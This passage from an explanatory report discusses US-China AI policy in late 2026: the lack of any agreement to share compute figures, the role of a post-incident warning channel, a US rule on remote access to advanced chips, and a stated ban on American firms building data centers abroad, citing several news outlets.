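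As of late November 2026, neither government is known to have agreed to exchange compute figures, set a common threshold or calculate anything jointly. A compute total would be useful before a model is released, but the incident channel is for warnings after something has gone wrong. Sharing methods for testing models could lead to a common way of counting operations, but nobody has announced that as a goal. The presidents were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

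Meanwhile, chip policy is dividing China and the United States. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the US rule of 16 November on remote access to advanced chips, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). If the rule works, fewer Chinese developers will be able to combine compute at home with advanced chips rented abroad, so fewer totals will need to be added up across the two blocs.

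Trump also said on 20 November that he would not let American companies build data centers outside the US. KJZZ reports that he announced penalties for companies that try. If the government enforced this, fewer new American data centers would fall under two countries' laws, but regulators would still need a rule about who counts the compute of those already operating in Europe and Asia.
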